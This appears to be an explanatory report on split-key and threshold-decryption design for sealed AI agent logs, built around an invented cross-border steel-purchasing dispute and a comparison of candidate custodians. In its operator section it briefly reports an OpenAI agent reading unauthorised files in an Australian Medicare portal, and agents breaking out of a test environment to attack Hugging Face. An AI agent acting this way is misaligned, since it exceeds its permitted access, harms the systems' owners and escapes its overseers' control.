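# Choosing custodians and thresholds for split keys that unseal AI agent records

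## How a split key seals a record, and the two ways it fails

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks for a person or company with little supervision. They read messages, call other software and, increasingly, negotiate and buy. A sealed agent record is an encrypted log of an agent's actions that the parties intend to read only in agreed circumstances. If a single key opens the log, whoever holds it can read everything, refuse to open anything, or lose the key. A split key divides this power among several custodians, who each hold one share, and a threshold sets how many must act together to open a record.

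In an invented case, a manufacturer in country A runs a purchasing agent that buys parts from the sales agent of a supplier in country B. The purchasing agent's records stay sealed for six years. The manufacturer is the operator, because it runs the agent whose actions are recorded, and the supplier is the counterparty. Six candidates could hold shares of the key: a court registry, a market regulator, a data-protection authority and the manufacturer, all in A, and the supplier and an independent trustee, both in B. Under the starting proposal, any four of the six can open a record together. Cryptographers write this rule as 4-of-6, or t-of-n in general.

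### What the record holds, and why anyone would want it shut

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for these logs. It is an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, with an expiry date of 29 August 2026. Each record contains the prompts the agent received, its replies, every tool call with its inputs and results, its written reasoning where the model provider exposes it, and system events, most of them with timestamps.

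Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts may contain personal identifiers, business secrets and passwords pasted in by mistake, that tool results may include personal data from databases, and that reasoning entries may contain inferences about a person's health or politics. In the purchasing case, the most damaging line is probably the instruction that tells the agent the highest price it may pay. A supplier who read it would have little reason to offer a lower price. The log also holds the supplier's offers and discounts, which its other customers would like to see. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, a proposal for decentralised auditing of AI systems, point out that exposed reasoning traces also help competitors copy the developer's model.

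The IETF draft puts the session identifier, the agent's vendor, and the start and end times in an unencrypted header, so an outsider can still see when the manufacturer was buying and for how long.

Suppose the agent orders ten times the steel the manufacturer wanted, the supplier ships it, and the manufacturer refuses to pay, saying the agent had no authority. The record would show what limit the prompt set, whether a person approved the order and what the sales agent had claimed beforehand. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a dispute of this kind to motivate its logging system. In it, one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's, harm follows, and a neutral party has to establish who asked whom for what without trusting either side. The system leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. It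 keeps the proposed action, the policy checks, the human approval, the command that ran and its effects, and these would be enough for the steel dispute.

Disputes can also arise late. The IETF draft recommends keeping records for at least twelve months and gives six months as the minimum under the European Union's AI Act. Six years is far longer than either period, and the key has to remain usable throughout.

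### Splitting a secret

The standard way to split a key is Shamir's secret sharing. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) states its two guarantees: any t shareholders can recover the secret, and any t − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

A small example shows how both can hold at once. Let the secret be 7 and let any two of three custodians be able to recover it. Work modulo 13, which means that after every calculation only the remainder on division by 13 counts. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

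f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 13).

The secret is the value at x = 0. Each custodian gets the remainder when the value at its own number is divided by 13. Custodian 1 gets 11, since f(1) = 11, custodian 2 gets 2, since f(2) = 15, and custodian 3 gets 6, since f(3) = 19.

Two points determine a line. Custodians 1 and 3 hold 11 and 6, so the slope is (6 − 11) ÷ (3 − 1), or −5 ÷ 2. Modulo 13, −5 is the same as 8, so the slope is 8 ÷ 2 = 4. Subtracting the slope from f(1) gives the secret, 11 − 4 = 7. The other two pairs of custodians give the same number.

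One point fixes nothing. Custodian 2 knows only that the line passes through 2 at x = 2. If the secret were 0, a slope of 1 would fit; if it were 5, a slope of 5 would fit. For each of the thirteen possible secrets there is exactly one slope that works, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so custodian 2 is no wiser than a stranger. (The modulus matters here. With ordinary whole numbers a share would give away something about the size of the secret, and a prime modulus also makes every division come out.)

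Higher thresholds need polynomials of higher degree. For a 4-of-6 split, the dealer chooses a cubic and hands out six points on it. Any four points determine the cubic, but with only three, every value of the secret is still possible. Real systems replace 13 with a prime hundreds of bits long.

### Opening one record without rebuilding the key

The custodians could open a record by pooling their shares and computing the key, but whoever then held the key could also open every other record under it, including six years of undisputed purchases. Threshold decryption avoids this. Boneh, Partap and Rotem define it as four procedures in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*.

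1. Key generation produces a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt, and one secret share for each custodian.
2. Encryption uses the public key alone. The manufacturer's logging software can seal thousands of records a day without contacting a custodian.
3. When a request to open a record arrives, each custodian that agrees applies its share to that record's ciphertext and sends out the result, a partial decryption.
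4. A combiner collects t partial decryptions and computes the plaintext.

In the toy example, the secret can also be computed from the shares of custodians 1 and 3 as a weighted sum with fixed weights 8 and 6: 8 × 11 + 6 × 6 = 124, which leaves 7 modulo 13. A common kind of threshold scheme does the same arithmetic in exponents. Each record carries a random-looking number C, and the key that unlocks the record is derived from C raised to the secret, C⁷. Custodian 1 sends C¹¹ and custodian 3 sends C⁶ as their partial decryptions. The combiner raises these to the powers 8 and 6 and multiplies the results to get C¹²⁴. Exponents also wrap round at 13, so C¹²⁴ equals C⁷, and the record can be opened without anyone computing the secret itself. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work back from C¹¹ to the share 11 either, and because every record has its own C, the partial decryptions for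 one record can't be used to open another.

*Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) describes a design that uses this method to audit transactions in decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on blockchains), with regulators as the custodians. Each regulator keeps its share in tamper-resistant hardware that requires two separate authentications.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which outsiders can check a language model's output by running the same request again. The platform splits a key t-of-n among the nodes of a network, but when someone challenges an output, the nodes send their shares to an enclave, a walled-off part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The enclave rebuilds the whole key, decrypts the request and the answer, and wipes its memory. A single leak from the enclave's hardware would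 expose every record under that key, although the platform limits the damage by changing keys periodically.

In threshold decryption, the combiner sees the plaintext, so the custodians have to agree on who combines the partial decryptions. In the purchasing case, the court registry is an obvious candidate. A custodian might also send an invalid partial decryption, which can spoil the opening and leave the others unable to tell who sent it. To address this, Boneh and colleagues describe "robust" schemes, in which each partial decryption comes with a proof of validity that anyone can check.

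### Who makes the key

So far, a dealer has chosen the secret and handed out the shares. This is simple, but the dealer knows the secret. If the manufacturer generates the key and keeps a copy, it can unseal records alone, despite the 4-of-6 rule. Using an outside dealer, such as a software vendor, leaves the same problem, because the other parties must trust that it deleted the key.

The custodians can instead generate the key together, without a dealer. In the example with three custodians and the modulus 13, each custodian picks a random line. Custodian 1 picks 2 + x, custodian 2 picks 4 + 2x, and custodian 3 picks 1 + x. Each sends every other custodian the value of its line at that custodian's number. Custodian 1 gets 3 from its own line, 6 from custodian 2 and 2 from custodian 3, and adds them to get 11. This is the same share it had before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 4x,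 but this time nobody has chosen or seen the key, 7. The custodians can still compute the matching public key by each publishing a disguised form of their own constant and combining the disguised values. Real protocols add checks that catch a custodian who sends inconsistent values.

In *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi*, regulators create their key with a protocol of this type, designed by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen. Joint generation looks clearly better for the purchasing case, but it requires all six custodians to take part in a setup session. Two of them may later be opponents in court, which is a reason to hold the session before any dispute arises.

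### Improper and failed openings

A split key can fail in two ways. An improper opening happens when someone reads a record even though the agreed conditions for opening it have not been met. A failed opening happens when a record that should be opened stays sealed because too few custodians can or will act.

Under a t-of-n rule, t custodians suffice for an improper opening. To cause a failed opening, enough of them must hold back that fewer than t remain, and n − t + 1 refusals do it, since they leave t − 1. A set of that size is a blocking group. For six custodians the numbers are:

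| Threshold t | Custodians who suffice for an improper opening | Refusals that suffice for a failed opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 |

Each row adds up to seven, or n + 1 in general, so raising the threshold by one means an improper opening needs one more accomplice and a blockade needs one fewer. At six of six, the manufacturer could veto any reading of its own agent's log, while at one of six, the supplier could look up the manufacturer's price ceiling whenever it liked. Every value of t involves this trade-off, and how likely each failure is at a given t depends on the custodians.

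The proposed threshold of four of six slightly favors secrecy, because opening a record takes four custodians and blocking it takes only three. But the threshold doesn't account for who the custodians are, which is already a problem because four of the six are in country A. Those four can open a record without anyone in country B, whose two custodians are one short of the three needed to block it.

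In this calculation, a custodian that cannot supply its share counts the same as one that refuses. A trustee may have gone bankrupt, a registry may have lost its share in a hardware migration, or a supplier may simply ignore the request. A court may be able to order an unwilling custodian to act, but once three of the six shares are permanently lost, no order can get the record opened. Nor can a court order undo an improper opening, because nobody can make a reader forget a price. The same calculation provides a way to make the records unreadable at the end of the six years. Once three custodians have destroyed their shares and every copy of them, the other three cannot open the records.

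Some papers write t for the number of colluders a scheme withstands, which is one fewer than the number needed to open a record. Huang and colleagues use t this way when they promise that up to t colluding auditors, with t below a third of the total, cannot reconstruct what they audit. Under this convention, the 4-of-6 rule has t = 3.

### Why collusion leaves no trace

An improper opening can go unnoticed, unlike a failed one, where somebody asks for a record and does not get it. Dziembowski and colleagues observe that if t shareholders pass their shares to one another, the dealer cannot tell that it happened, let alone prove it to a judge. The colluders work on a copy of the ciphertext, leaving the original unchanged. They also do not need to read the whole record. With secure multiparty computation, a technique for computing a joint result from inputs that stay private, four custodians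 could learn only whether the manufacturer's ceiling was above a certain price, without seeing one another's shares.

A leaked share is also poor evidence of who leaked it. In the toy example, custodians 1 and 3 can reconstruct the line and compute f(2) = 2, which is custodian 2's share. They can then sell it and let custodian 2 take the blame. Boneh and colleagues note that this works in many common threshold decryption schemes, and that a more careful group would sell a jointly made master key that cannot be traced to anyone. They call this a risk-free profit for the sellers.

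Official logs give only partial protection. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* describes a system that records every decryption on a blockchain, which catches a regulator who misuses the proper procedure, but custodians who combine their partial decryptions elsewhere leave no entry in the log. Both groups of cryptographers build schemes that would expose or punish colluders, but in an ordinary scheme, protection against secret opening depends on who the custodians are.

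### What agent-logging designs say about reading

Most agent-logging designs from 2026 chiefly address a different danger, that the operator rewrites the log. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries so that an agent cannot forge its own history. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, links the entries so that any later edit shows. It erases the encrypted contents after the retention period, but the chain of entries can still be checked. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) uses "sealing" to mean signing and timestamping an agent's run, and focuses on tampering, replay and the removal of secrets. The format of Birkholz and colleagues also relies on signatures. This work matters for a split key because opening a falsified record achieves nothing, but it does not settle who may open a record.

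Designs that address who can read the records usually give that power to one party. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) has each service that an agent calls sign a receipt and encrypt it to the agent's owner. Only the owner can read the receipts, and if the owner loses the key, past receipts become unreadable; the first version does not cover key escrow. The receipts also hold hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the inputs and outputs, not the text itself, so opening one would confirm that a given order matches but not reveal a forgotten price. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the operator holds a master secret and derives a separate key for every event, which lets it show an auditor three events out of a thousand. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this selectivity depends on a cooperative audit, because an auditor who obtains the key for a batch of events, by subpoena for instance,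 can read the entire batch. Both arrangements are 1-of-1 rules, so in the steel dispute the manufacturer would be the only possible reader and a blocking group by itself.

Two designs split keys. EigenAI distributes its key shares among the nodes of its verification network. *TRUST* encrypts each segment of a reasoning trace under its own key and distributes the keys by a k-of-n scheme. It gives an auditor only the keys for the segments assigned to it and their immediate context. In both designs, the holders of the key shares are participants in the system's own network, not outside institutions such as a court registry or a data-protection authority. They put up money that they forfeit for misconduct.

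A brief search of research preprints and the web found no documented deployment that splits the keys to agent records among outside institutions, though an unpublished one may exist. The closest of these published designs is the one for decentralised finance, but its records are of blockchain transactions and only regulators hold key shares. The purchasing case gives shares to the two companies whose dispute the record is supposed to settle.

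## What each candidate custodian gains from opening or blocking a record

The manufacturer and the supplier have the most obvious stakes in a sealed record, but the other four candidates also have reasons to open one too readily or to leave it shut. A threshold counts approvals regardless of the reasons for them. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) describes security cameras whose recordings open only when k of n members approve. The default is a strict majority, k = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, so six members give k = 4, the same as the starting proposal. The paper treats approval by k members as a governance decision, not a failure of the cryptography, so the safeguard depends on why those members agreed.

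Holding a share also makes it easier for a custodian with a stake to get the outcome it wants. If the supplier wants a record opened, it already holds one of the four shares needed and has to persuade only three other custodians, whereas an outsider such as the manufacturer's insurer has to persuade four. If the manufacturer wants the record kept shut, it needs only two other custodians to refuse or fail to answer.

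A candidate's suitability depends partly on what it would gain from an improper opening, what it would gain by refusing or stalling, whether it can keep a key share safe and usable for six years, and what it would suffer for misconduct.

### Courts

A court can order custodians to open a record, hold one of the key shares through its registry, or do both. If it only holds a share, any four of the other five custodians can open a record that a judge has refused to open. A court that only gives orders can get a record opened only if enough custodians are within its jurisdiction.

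Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, separates jobs of this kind in a design for petitions whose signatures become public only once enough people have signed. It has five roles:

- An architect fixes the terms and never receives a signature.
- A registrar checks who is eligible to sign.
- A collection service checks and counts the encrypted signatures.
- An auditor settles complaints about signatures that went missing.
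- Several trustees hold shares of the key, and a set number of them must cooperate to decrypt.

Cashman separates the number of signatures that justifies publication from the number of trustees needed to carry it out. The purchasing case needs the same distinction. The two companies can write the conditions for opening before any dispute, a storage service can keep the encrypted log, and a judge can decide whether those conditions are met and opening is justified. The custodians then use four key shares to supply the partial decryptions needed to open the log.

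A court registry has little to gain from reading about steel prices. An improper opening would more likely come from a bribed clerk, pressure from the government or an intruder. The registry may delay opening a record for mundane reasons, since it has a backlog and will want an order from its own judges. If the supplier sues in country B, the registry in country A may wait until a court in A recognises the foreign order.

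Evidence from the United States suggests that courts may not guard secrets well. In August 2025 the federal judiciary confirmed "escalated cyberattacks" on its electronic filing system in U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025). It acknowledged that the system contains sealed filings but did not say whether the attackers had taken any. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) reported that the intruders used stolen credentials and a weakness in an outdated server, kept their access for several years, searched specifically for sealed records and stole some.

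The account of the theft comes from two unnamed people and a report that the reporters saw only in part. Only the unnamed people attributed the theft to Russia. But there is on-the-record evidence that the system was weak. Judge Michael Scudder, who chairs the judiciary's technology committee, had told Congress that summer that the systems were "outdated, unsustainable due to cyber risks, and require replacement", as Fritze (2025) reported in *Federal judiciary says it is the victim of ‘escalated cyberattacks’*.

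The 2025 attackers exploited vulnerabilities similar to those behind a breach in 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026). The weakness persisted for five years, which is worrying because a share in the purchasing case has to last six. The judiciary has since brought forward its replacement system by two to three years, and six district courts were due to start testing parts of it in 2026.

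Courts also rely on outside vendors. In March 2026 an intruder got into C-Track, a case-management system that a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters runs for courts in eleven US states, Canada and the US Virgin Islands. The vendor noticed on 30 June, and the New Hampshire Supreme Court received the affected files for review in mid-August, according to NHPR's *NH Supreme Court data breached in North American cybersecurity incident* (2026). New Hampshire found names and addresses but nothing more sensitive. Thomson Reuters conceded that sealed information from some of the other courts "may have been impacted", in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US and Canadian Court Records Breached Following Thomson Reuters Incident*.

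These breaches count less against a registry as custodian than they seem to, because a stolen share, unlike a stolen sealed document, reveals nothing by itself. The thief would still have only three custodians left to corrupt instead of four, possibly for years before anyone noticed the theft. A registry can lower the risk by keeping its share on hardware separate from the filing system, which is not much of a burden because it will rarely use the share.

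The breaches are a stronger argument against letting the registry combine the partial decryptions, because it would probably file the plaintext in the kind of system the attackers searched.

After an attack, courts may also restrict their records so tightly that legitimate readers can't get at them. In the summer of 2025, several US courts went back to paper for sealed filings. By late September, more than twenty had issued orders that let lawyers file sealed documents electronically but let nobody view them electronically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). A reporter for the news site Court Watch (2025) then asked clerks in a dozen federal districts for documents that judges had since unsealed. Half of the clerks' offices uploaded the document and the rest did not reply. In this small, informal test, half of the openings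 failed, with no ill will on anyone's part.

Attacks can also stop a court service. In October 2026, an attack on a contractor, BAE Systems, halted the notices that tell creditors and debtors about hearings in US bankruptcy cases. At least fourteen states reported disruption, according to Cybernews' *Cyberattack throws US bankruptcy courts into chaos nationwide*. A registry that depends on a contractor to run its key hardware could stop responding for the same reason.

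If a registry mishandles its share, the two companies probably can't do much about it. Many countries shield courts from claims for damages, and outside scrutiny is hard to impose. When Senator Ron Wyden asked for an independent public review of the US hacks, the judiciary's administrative office sidestepped the request and described its modernisation plans instead, Court Watch reported.

### Regulators

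Unlike a court, a regulator goes looking for wrongdoing. The market regulator might want to search six years of purchases for signs of price-fixing among steel suppliers, even though nobody has complained. The data-protection authority might want to see what the agents did with personal data. If either were a custodian, it would help decide whether its own request to open the records was justified.

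*Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* has the purest form of this conflict, because its design gives regulators all the shares. They are allowed to decrypt only under listed legal triggers, such as the international rule that customer details must accompany a transfer of crypto-assets. But decryption requires only t shares and can't check whether a trigger applies, so any t regulators can read a transaction without legal grounds.

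One remedy is to bar a regulator from using its share to support its own request. The market regulator would then need four of the other five custodians, and any two of them could block the request. The regulator's share would still work, so three other custodians could still join it in a forbidden opening, but they would know they were breaking the rule.

A regulator loses little from the bar if it can demand the logs directly. The European Union's AI Act lets authorities do this for systems it classes as high-risk. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers) to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Under Article 21, a provider must give an authority access to the logs on a reasoned request, and under Article 78 the authority must protect trade secrets and secure the data it receives.

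These duties are of limited use in the purchasing case. They are not yet in force, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. An agent that buys steel is also probably not a high-risk system. The duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a manufacturer that holds the encrypted file but only one of the six shares could argue that it has no readable log to hand over. A regulator that foresees this argument has a legitimate reason to want its own share.

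If the regulators fail as custodians in a private dispute, it will probably be because they have little interest in the outcome. The market regulator gains nothing by spending staff time on whether a manufacturer owes for ten times too much steel, and its statute may not let it take part. The data-protection authority has a professional reason to refuse to unseal the log, since it may name employees who have nothing to do with the dispute.

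The best-documented case of how a regulator guards secrets is that of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. On 26 February 2025, the OCC (2025) announced that it had resolved an incident affecting a "limited number" of email accounts and that there was no sign of impact on the financial sector. Six weeks later, it told Congress that the incident was a major one. The intruders had read highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, and the OCC's acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

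Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, cite a draft of the agency's letter to Congress, which says intruders had access to about 103 mailboxes and 150,000 emails from May 2023 until early 2025. They got in through an administrator's account, and Microsoft's security staff alerted the agency. A key share on dedicated hardware is harder to break into than a mailbox, but a careless administrator can undo that advantage. Anyone who controls the administrator's account might not need to copy the share, because they could instruct the hardware to produce partial decryptions.

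JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then paused electronic sharing with the OCC, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Some banks had learned the extent of the breach from the press. OCC examiners still had access on the banks' premises, and Citigroup kept sharing information electronically.

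Custodians of a split key might react the same way. If the market regulator in A suffered a breach, the trustee in B would have grounds to withhold its partial decryptions from any opening involving the regulator. An improper opening, or the fear of one, could then cause later openings to fail.

A regulator answers mainly to the legislature. In the OCC's case, committees of both houses of Congress asked for more information, and its acting head promised "full accountability". Neither the requests nor the promise would compensate the supplier if its discounts leaked.

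### The operator

The manufacturer has the least to gain from an improper opening of its own agent's records, because its software handled every message before sealing it and the company may well have kept a copy. But it can gain time by blocking an opening. If the log shows that the manufacturer's prompt authorised the large steel order, the supplier has to argue without that evidence while the record stays shut, and may settle for less if it is short of cash.

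A 2026 case shows how much an operator controls when it alone holds the records. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files it had no permission to see. OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing its agents' earlier activity, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles this timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

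For about 58 of those 84 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, although it presumably had the records from which it later found out. It then knew for about 26 days before telling the government. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company that was stalling would give the same explanation, so the case doesn't establish the motive. It does show that an operator with sole control of the records can take nearly four weeks to make a disclosure it accepts it owes.

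The government was also slow. Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email on 11 September, reported the incident to the national cyber-security authorities on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, based on emails and text messages. A public custodian could easily take twelve days to answer a request for a partial decryption.

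A split key probably would not have helped, because the Australian government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, so the government had no reason to ask for a record. Sealed records help a party that already suspects something, as the supplier in the steel dispute does because of its unpaid invoice. If the purchasing agent had instead copied files from the supplier's server without leaving a trace, the supplier would never request the record, whatever the threshold. The opening conditions would have to require the manufacturer to report such an incident itself.

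OpenAI was more open about another incident. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. In August, METR published its findings, including that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It could hardly have established this without the agents' records.

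So an operator will sometimes voluntarily open its records to a critical reader. But OpenAI had less to gain from silence because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and METR could read the records only because OpenAI allowed it to. In a dispute over a steel order, the supplier could not count on either prior publicity or the operator's permission.

The manufacturer can also have good reasons to refuse. Its log contains its price ceilings, its supplier list and the instructions that make its agent a good negotiator. Fritze notes that US federal courts often let companies keep proprietary information out of public view. The objection is strongest against a request for "all records from March" and weak against a request for the log of one order, which threshold decryption lets the custodians open without unsealing the others. The breadth of the request is therefore a fair test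 of whether the manufacturer is protecting secrets or stalling. Making its consent necessary would give it a veto, which a plain threshold can't express.

The manufacturer's ability to guard its share is hard to separate from its willingness. A large company can afford good hardware, but if it would rather keep the record shut, losing the share is the easiest way to refuse, and it looks like an accident. In many legal systems, a judge may hold the loss of evidence against the party that lost it. This deters the manufacturer while the two companies are in litigation, but it is a weaker deterrent in year five if the manufacturer has merged with a competitor and nobody remembers where the hardware is.

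### The counterparty

In the steel dispute, the supplier needs the purchasing agent's log to prove its claim, because its own system will have the messages its sales agent received but not the instructions behind them.

The same log would be valuable to the supplier even without a dispute. It contains the manufacturer's price ceiling and, if the agent asked several firms for quotes, their prices as well. A supplier that knows a rival's last three quotes can bid just below them, or match them and stop competing. In many countries, exchanging current prices with a competitor is itself an offence, so an improper opening could also lead to a case by the market regulator. The supplier has less to gain from older records. A five-year-old quote is a poor guide to today's steel price, although a price ceiling from that time may still show how far above its first offer the manufacturer is willing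 to go.

The supplier's interests reverse when the record would hurt it. Suppose the manufacturer says the sales agent lied about delivery times and asks for the log to prove it. The supplier then wants the record to stay sealed. When the two companies set up the key, they can't predict which of them will want a record opened, but in a real dispute one will most likely ask and the other will refuse.

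Their votes then cancel out, in a sense, and the neutral custodians decide. The company that asks to open the record has one share and needs three of the four neutral custodians to join it, so the company that refuses needs two of them to stay out. Under the starting proposal, two slow or indifferent neutral custodians therefore help the refusing company as much as two corrupt ones.

If both companies want the record opened, they hold two shares and need two more. Opening it then usually does little harm to them, but it can harm others whose data is in the log, such as employees and the rival suppliers who sent quotes. These third parties hold no shares, so only the neutral custodians can speak for them.

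The supplier may be the weakest custodian of the six, particularly if it is a small firm without security staff. If it misused its role, it would face penalties under its contract with the manufacturer and lose the manufacturer's business, but losing that business stops mattering once the two have fallen out.

### Independent trustees

The trustee is in B because it has no interest in steel. Several types of institution could fill this role, and Cashman gives law firms, regulators, unions and ombudspersons as examples of a single independent custodian. Cashman argues that professional duties, contractual penalties, audits and reputation can make such a custodian credible, but the participants still have to trust one organisation that could inspect, alter, suppress or leak what it holds.

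Cashman also works out how much trust a participant needs when the custodian may turn out to be a fraud. Let h be the harm from a leak, k the cost of taking part, and R the benefit if the custodian is honest, after subtracting k. Taking part is worthwhile only if the probability that the custodian is honest is at least

(h + k) / (h + k + R).

The formula concerns people who sign a petition, but it also applies to a company choosing a trustee. Say a leak of its price ceilings would cost the manufacturer 880,000 euros, the arrangement costs 20,000 to set up, and usable records are worth a further 100,000. The minimum confidence it needs in the trustee is then 900,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 90 percent. A company might not be that sure of any single law firm over six years. With a split key, one dishonest trustee can't open anything, so the company instead needs to be 90 percent sure that no four custodians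 will combine their shares. That is much easier if the custodians are really separate.

The trustee's independence depends first on who pays it. A law firm owes loyalty to its clients, so if the supplier chose the firm and pays its fees, the supplier has close to two key shares. The two would then need only one more custodian to refuse in order to block an opening. An auditor has a similar conflict if it also checks the manufacturer's accounts and wants to keep that contract. A notary is more independent in countries where notaries hold public office and owe duties to both sides of a transaction. Splitting the trustee's fee between the two companies helps, though a trustee that depends on both may still be reluctant to offend either.

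Universities and non-profits depend less on the two companies, but they bring other risks. A university will almost certainly exist in six years, but the research group that took on the share may not, and a departing researcher can leave behind a hardware token that nobody else knows how to use. A non-profit may lose its grant, or its mission may bias its judgement. An organisation that campaigns for transparency will tend to favour opening records, while one that campaigns for privacy will tend to favour keeping them sealed.

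Commercial trustees such as law firms can also merge or dissolve, so someone has to decide in advance who inherits their share of the key. A merger could even give that share to a firm that represents the manufacturer.

The main advantage of lawyers, notaries and auditors as custodians is that they are subject to professional discipline. They can lose the right to practise even if the injured party doesn't sue, and that penalty is heavier than anything likely to happen to a registry or a regulator. A university or a non-profit risks only its reputation and whatever damages its contract provides for. Cashman recommends fixing legal duties and penalties in advance, and choosing trustees from institutions with different interests.

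### The six candidates compared

| Candidate | Reason to open improperly | Reason to refuse or delay | Ability to guard a share for six years | Penalty for misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court registry (A) | Weak; bribery, pressure or intrusion more likely than self-interest | Backlog; waits for an order from its own judges | Will outlast the records; US evidence shows weak systems and reliance on vendors | Light; hard for the companies to enforce |
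| Market regulator (A) | Strong when it is investigating | No interest in private disputes; limited legal powers | Will probably outlast the records; the OCC breach went unnoticed for more than a year | Political oversight; no compensation for the companies |
| Data-protection authority (A) | Moderate, in privacy investigations | Strong; protects people named in the log | Much the same as the market regulator | Political oversight; embarrassing for a privacy body |
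| Manufacturer, the operator (A) | Very weak; has already seen the content | Strong when the log would hurt it; also has real trade secrets | Good if it wants to; a "lost" share is a cheap refusal | A judge may hold the loss against it |
| Supplier, the counterparty (B) | Strong; price ceilings and rivals' quotes | Strong when the log would hurt it | Possibly the weakest of the six | Contract damages; loss of a customer |
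| Independent trustee (B) | Weak, unless someone pays it | Depends on who pays it | Varies; may merge, close or lose the staff responsible | Heavy for lawyers, notaries and auditors; light for others |

The steel dispute tests the starting proposal well. The supplier asks for the record and the manufacturer refuses. Once a judge has ruled, the registry acts and the trustee follows, which gives the supplier three of the four shares it needs. The market regulator sees no reason to get involved, and the data-protection authority worries about the employees in the log. If both stay out, the record remains shut in the kind of dispute it was meant to settle, even though only the manufacturer has acted out of self-interest.

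Judging by incentives alone, an improper opening looks harder. The supplier has the strongest motive, but it would have to persuade three custodians from among the registry, the two regulators and the trustee, none of which wants the prices for itself. The market regulator would face a similar task if it tried to open a record to look for price-fixing without prior grounds for suspicion. This assumes that each custodian decides for itself, which is doubtful for the four that answer to the same state.

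The table supports keeping all six candidates for now, on three conditions. The registry and both regulators should agree in advance to supply their partial decryptions by a fixed deadline once a judge has approved an opening, so that openings don't fail because a custodian is indifferent. Neither regulator should use its share to support its own investigation. The supplier should not be the only one paying the trustee.

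The bar on regulators should not extend to the two companies, even though they are at least as partial. If both companies were excluded from their own dispute, all four remaining custodians would have to agree, and a single slow registry could keep the record sealed.

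## Testing whether custodians are independent of one another

The six candidates protect the records only if they decide separately. Several custodians are under common control when one company, person or state can make them act together. Anyone who directs or compromises that controller has all of their shares at once.

### Counting who can make whom act

Before they create the key, the manufacturer and the supplier can draw up a register of possible controllers. For each custodian, they list its owner, its main source of money, its home state, whoever appoints its head, and the software and hosting it uses for its key share. With invented entries, the register for the purchasing case might look like this:

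| Custodian | Owner | Main source of money | Home state | Who appoints its head | Software and hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court registry | State A | Justice ministry | A | Judicial council | Vendor V; state data centre |
| Market regulator | State A | Levy on companies | A | Finance minister | Vendor V; state data centre |
| Data-protection authority | State A | Parliament | A | Parliament | Vendor V; state data centre |
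| Manufacturer | Many shareholders | Sales | A | Its board | Vendor V; cloud company W |
| Supplier | One family | Sales, 60 percent of them to the manufacturer | B | The family | Vendor V; cloud company W |
| Independent trustee | Partners of a law firm | Fees from both companies | B | The partners | Vendor U; its own premises |

For each name in the register, the two companies then count the custodians it could make act. State A could make four act, since three are its own bodies and its courts can give orders to the manufacturer. State B could make two act. Vendor V could make five act by sending them a software update that changes what their key hardware does. The manufacturer's count includes itself and perhaps the supplier, which makes 60 percent of its sales to the manufacturer and could hardly afford to lose them.

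This takes some judgement. Ownership, a power of dismissal and a power to give legal orders clearly count, while money counts only if the payer could realistically use it to get its way. (A custodian that merely tends to follow another's lead is a matter for the probabilities used in calculating a threshold.)

Suppose a controller reaches r of the n custodians, and opening a record takes t. The controller can open records alone if it has at least t shares, so to prevent this the parties need

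r ≤ t − 1.

If the controller instead tells its custodians to refuse, n − r others remain. They can still open the record as long as n − r ≥ t, which rearranges to

r ≤ n − t.

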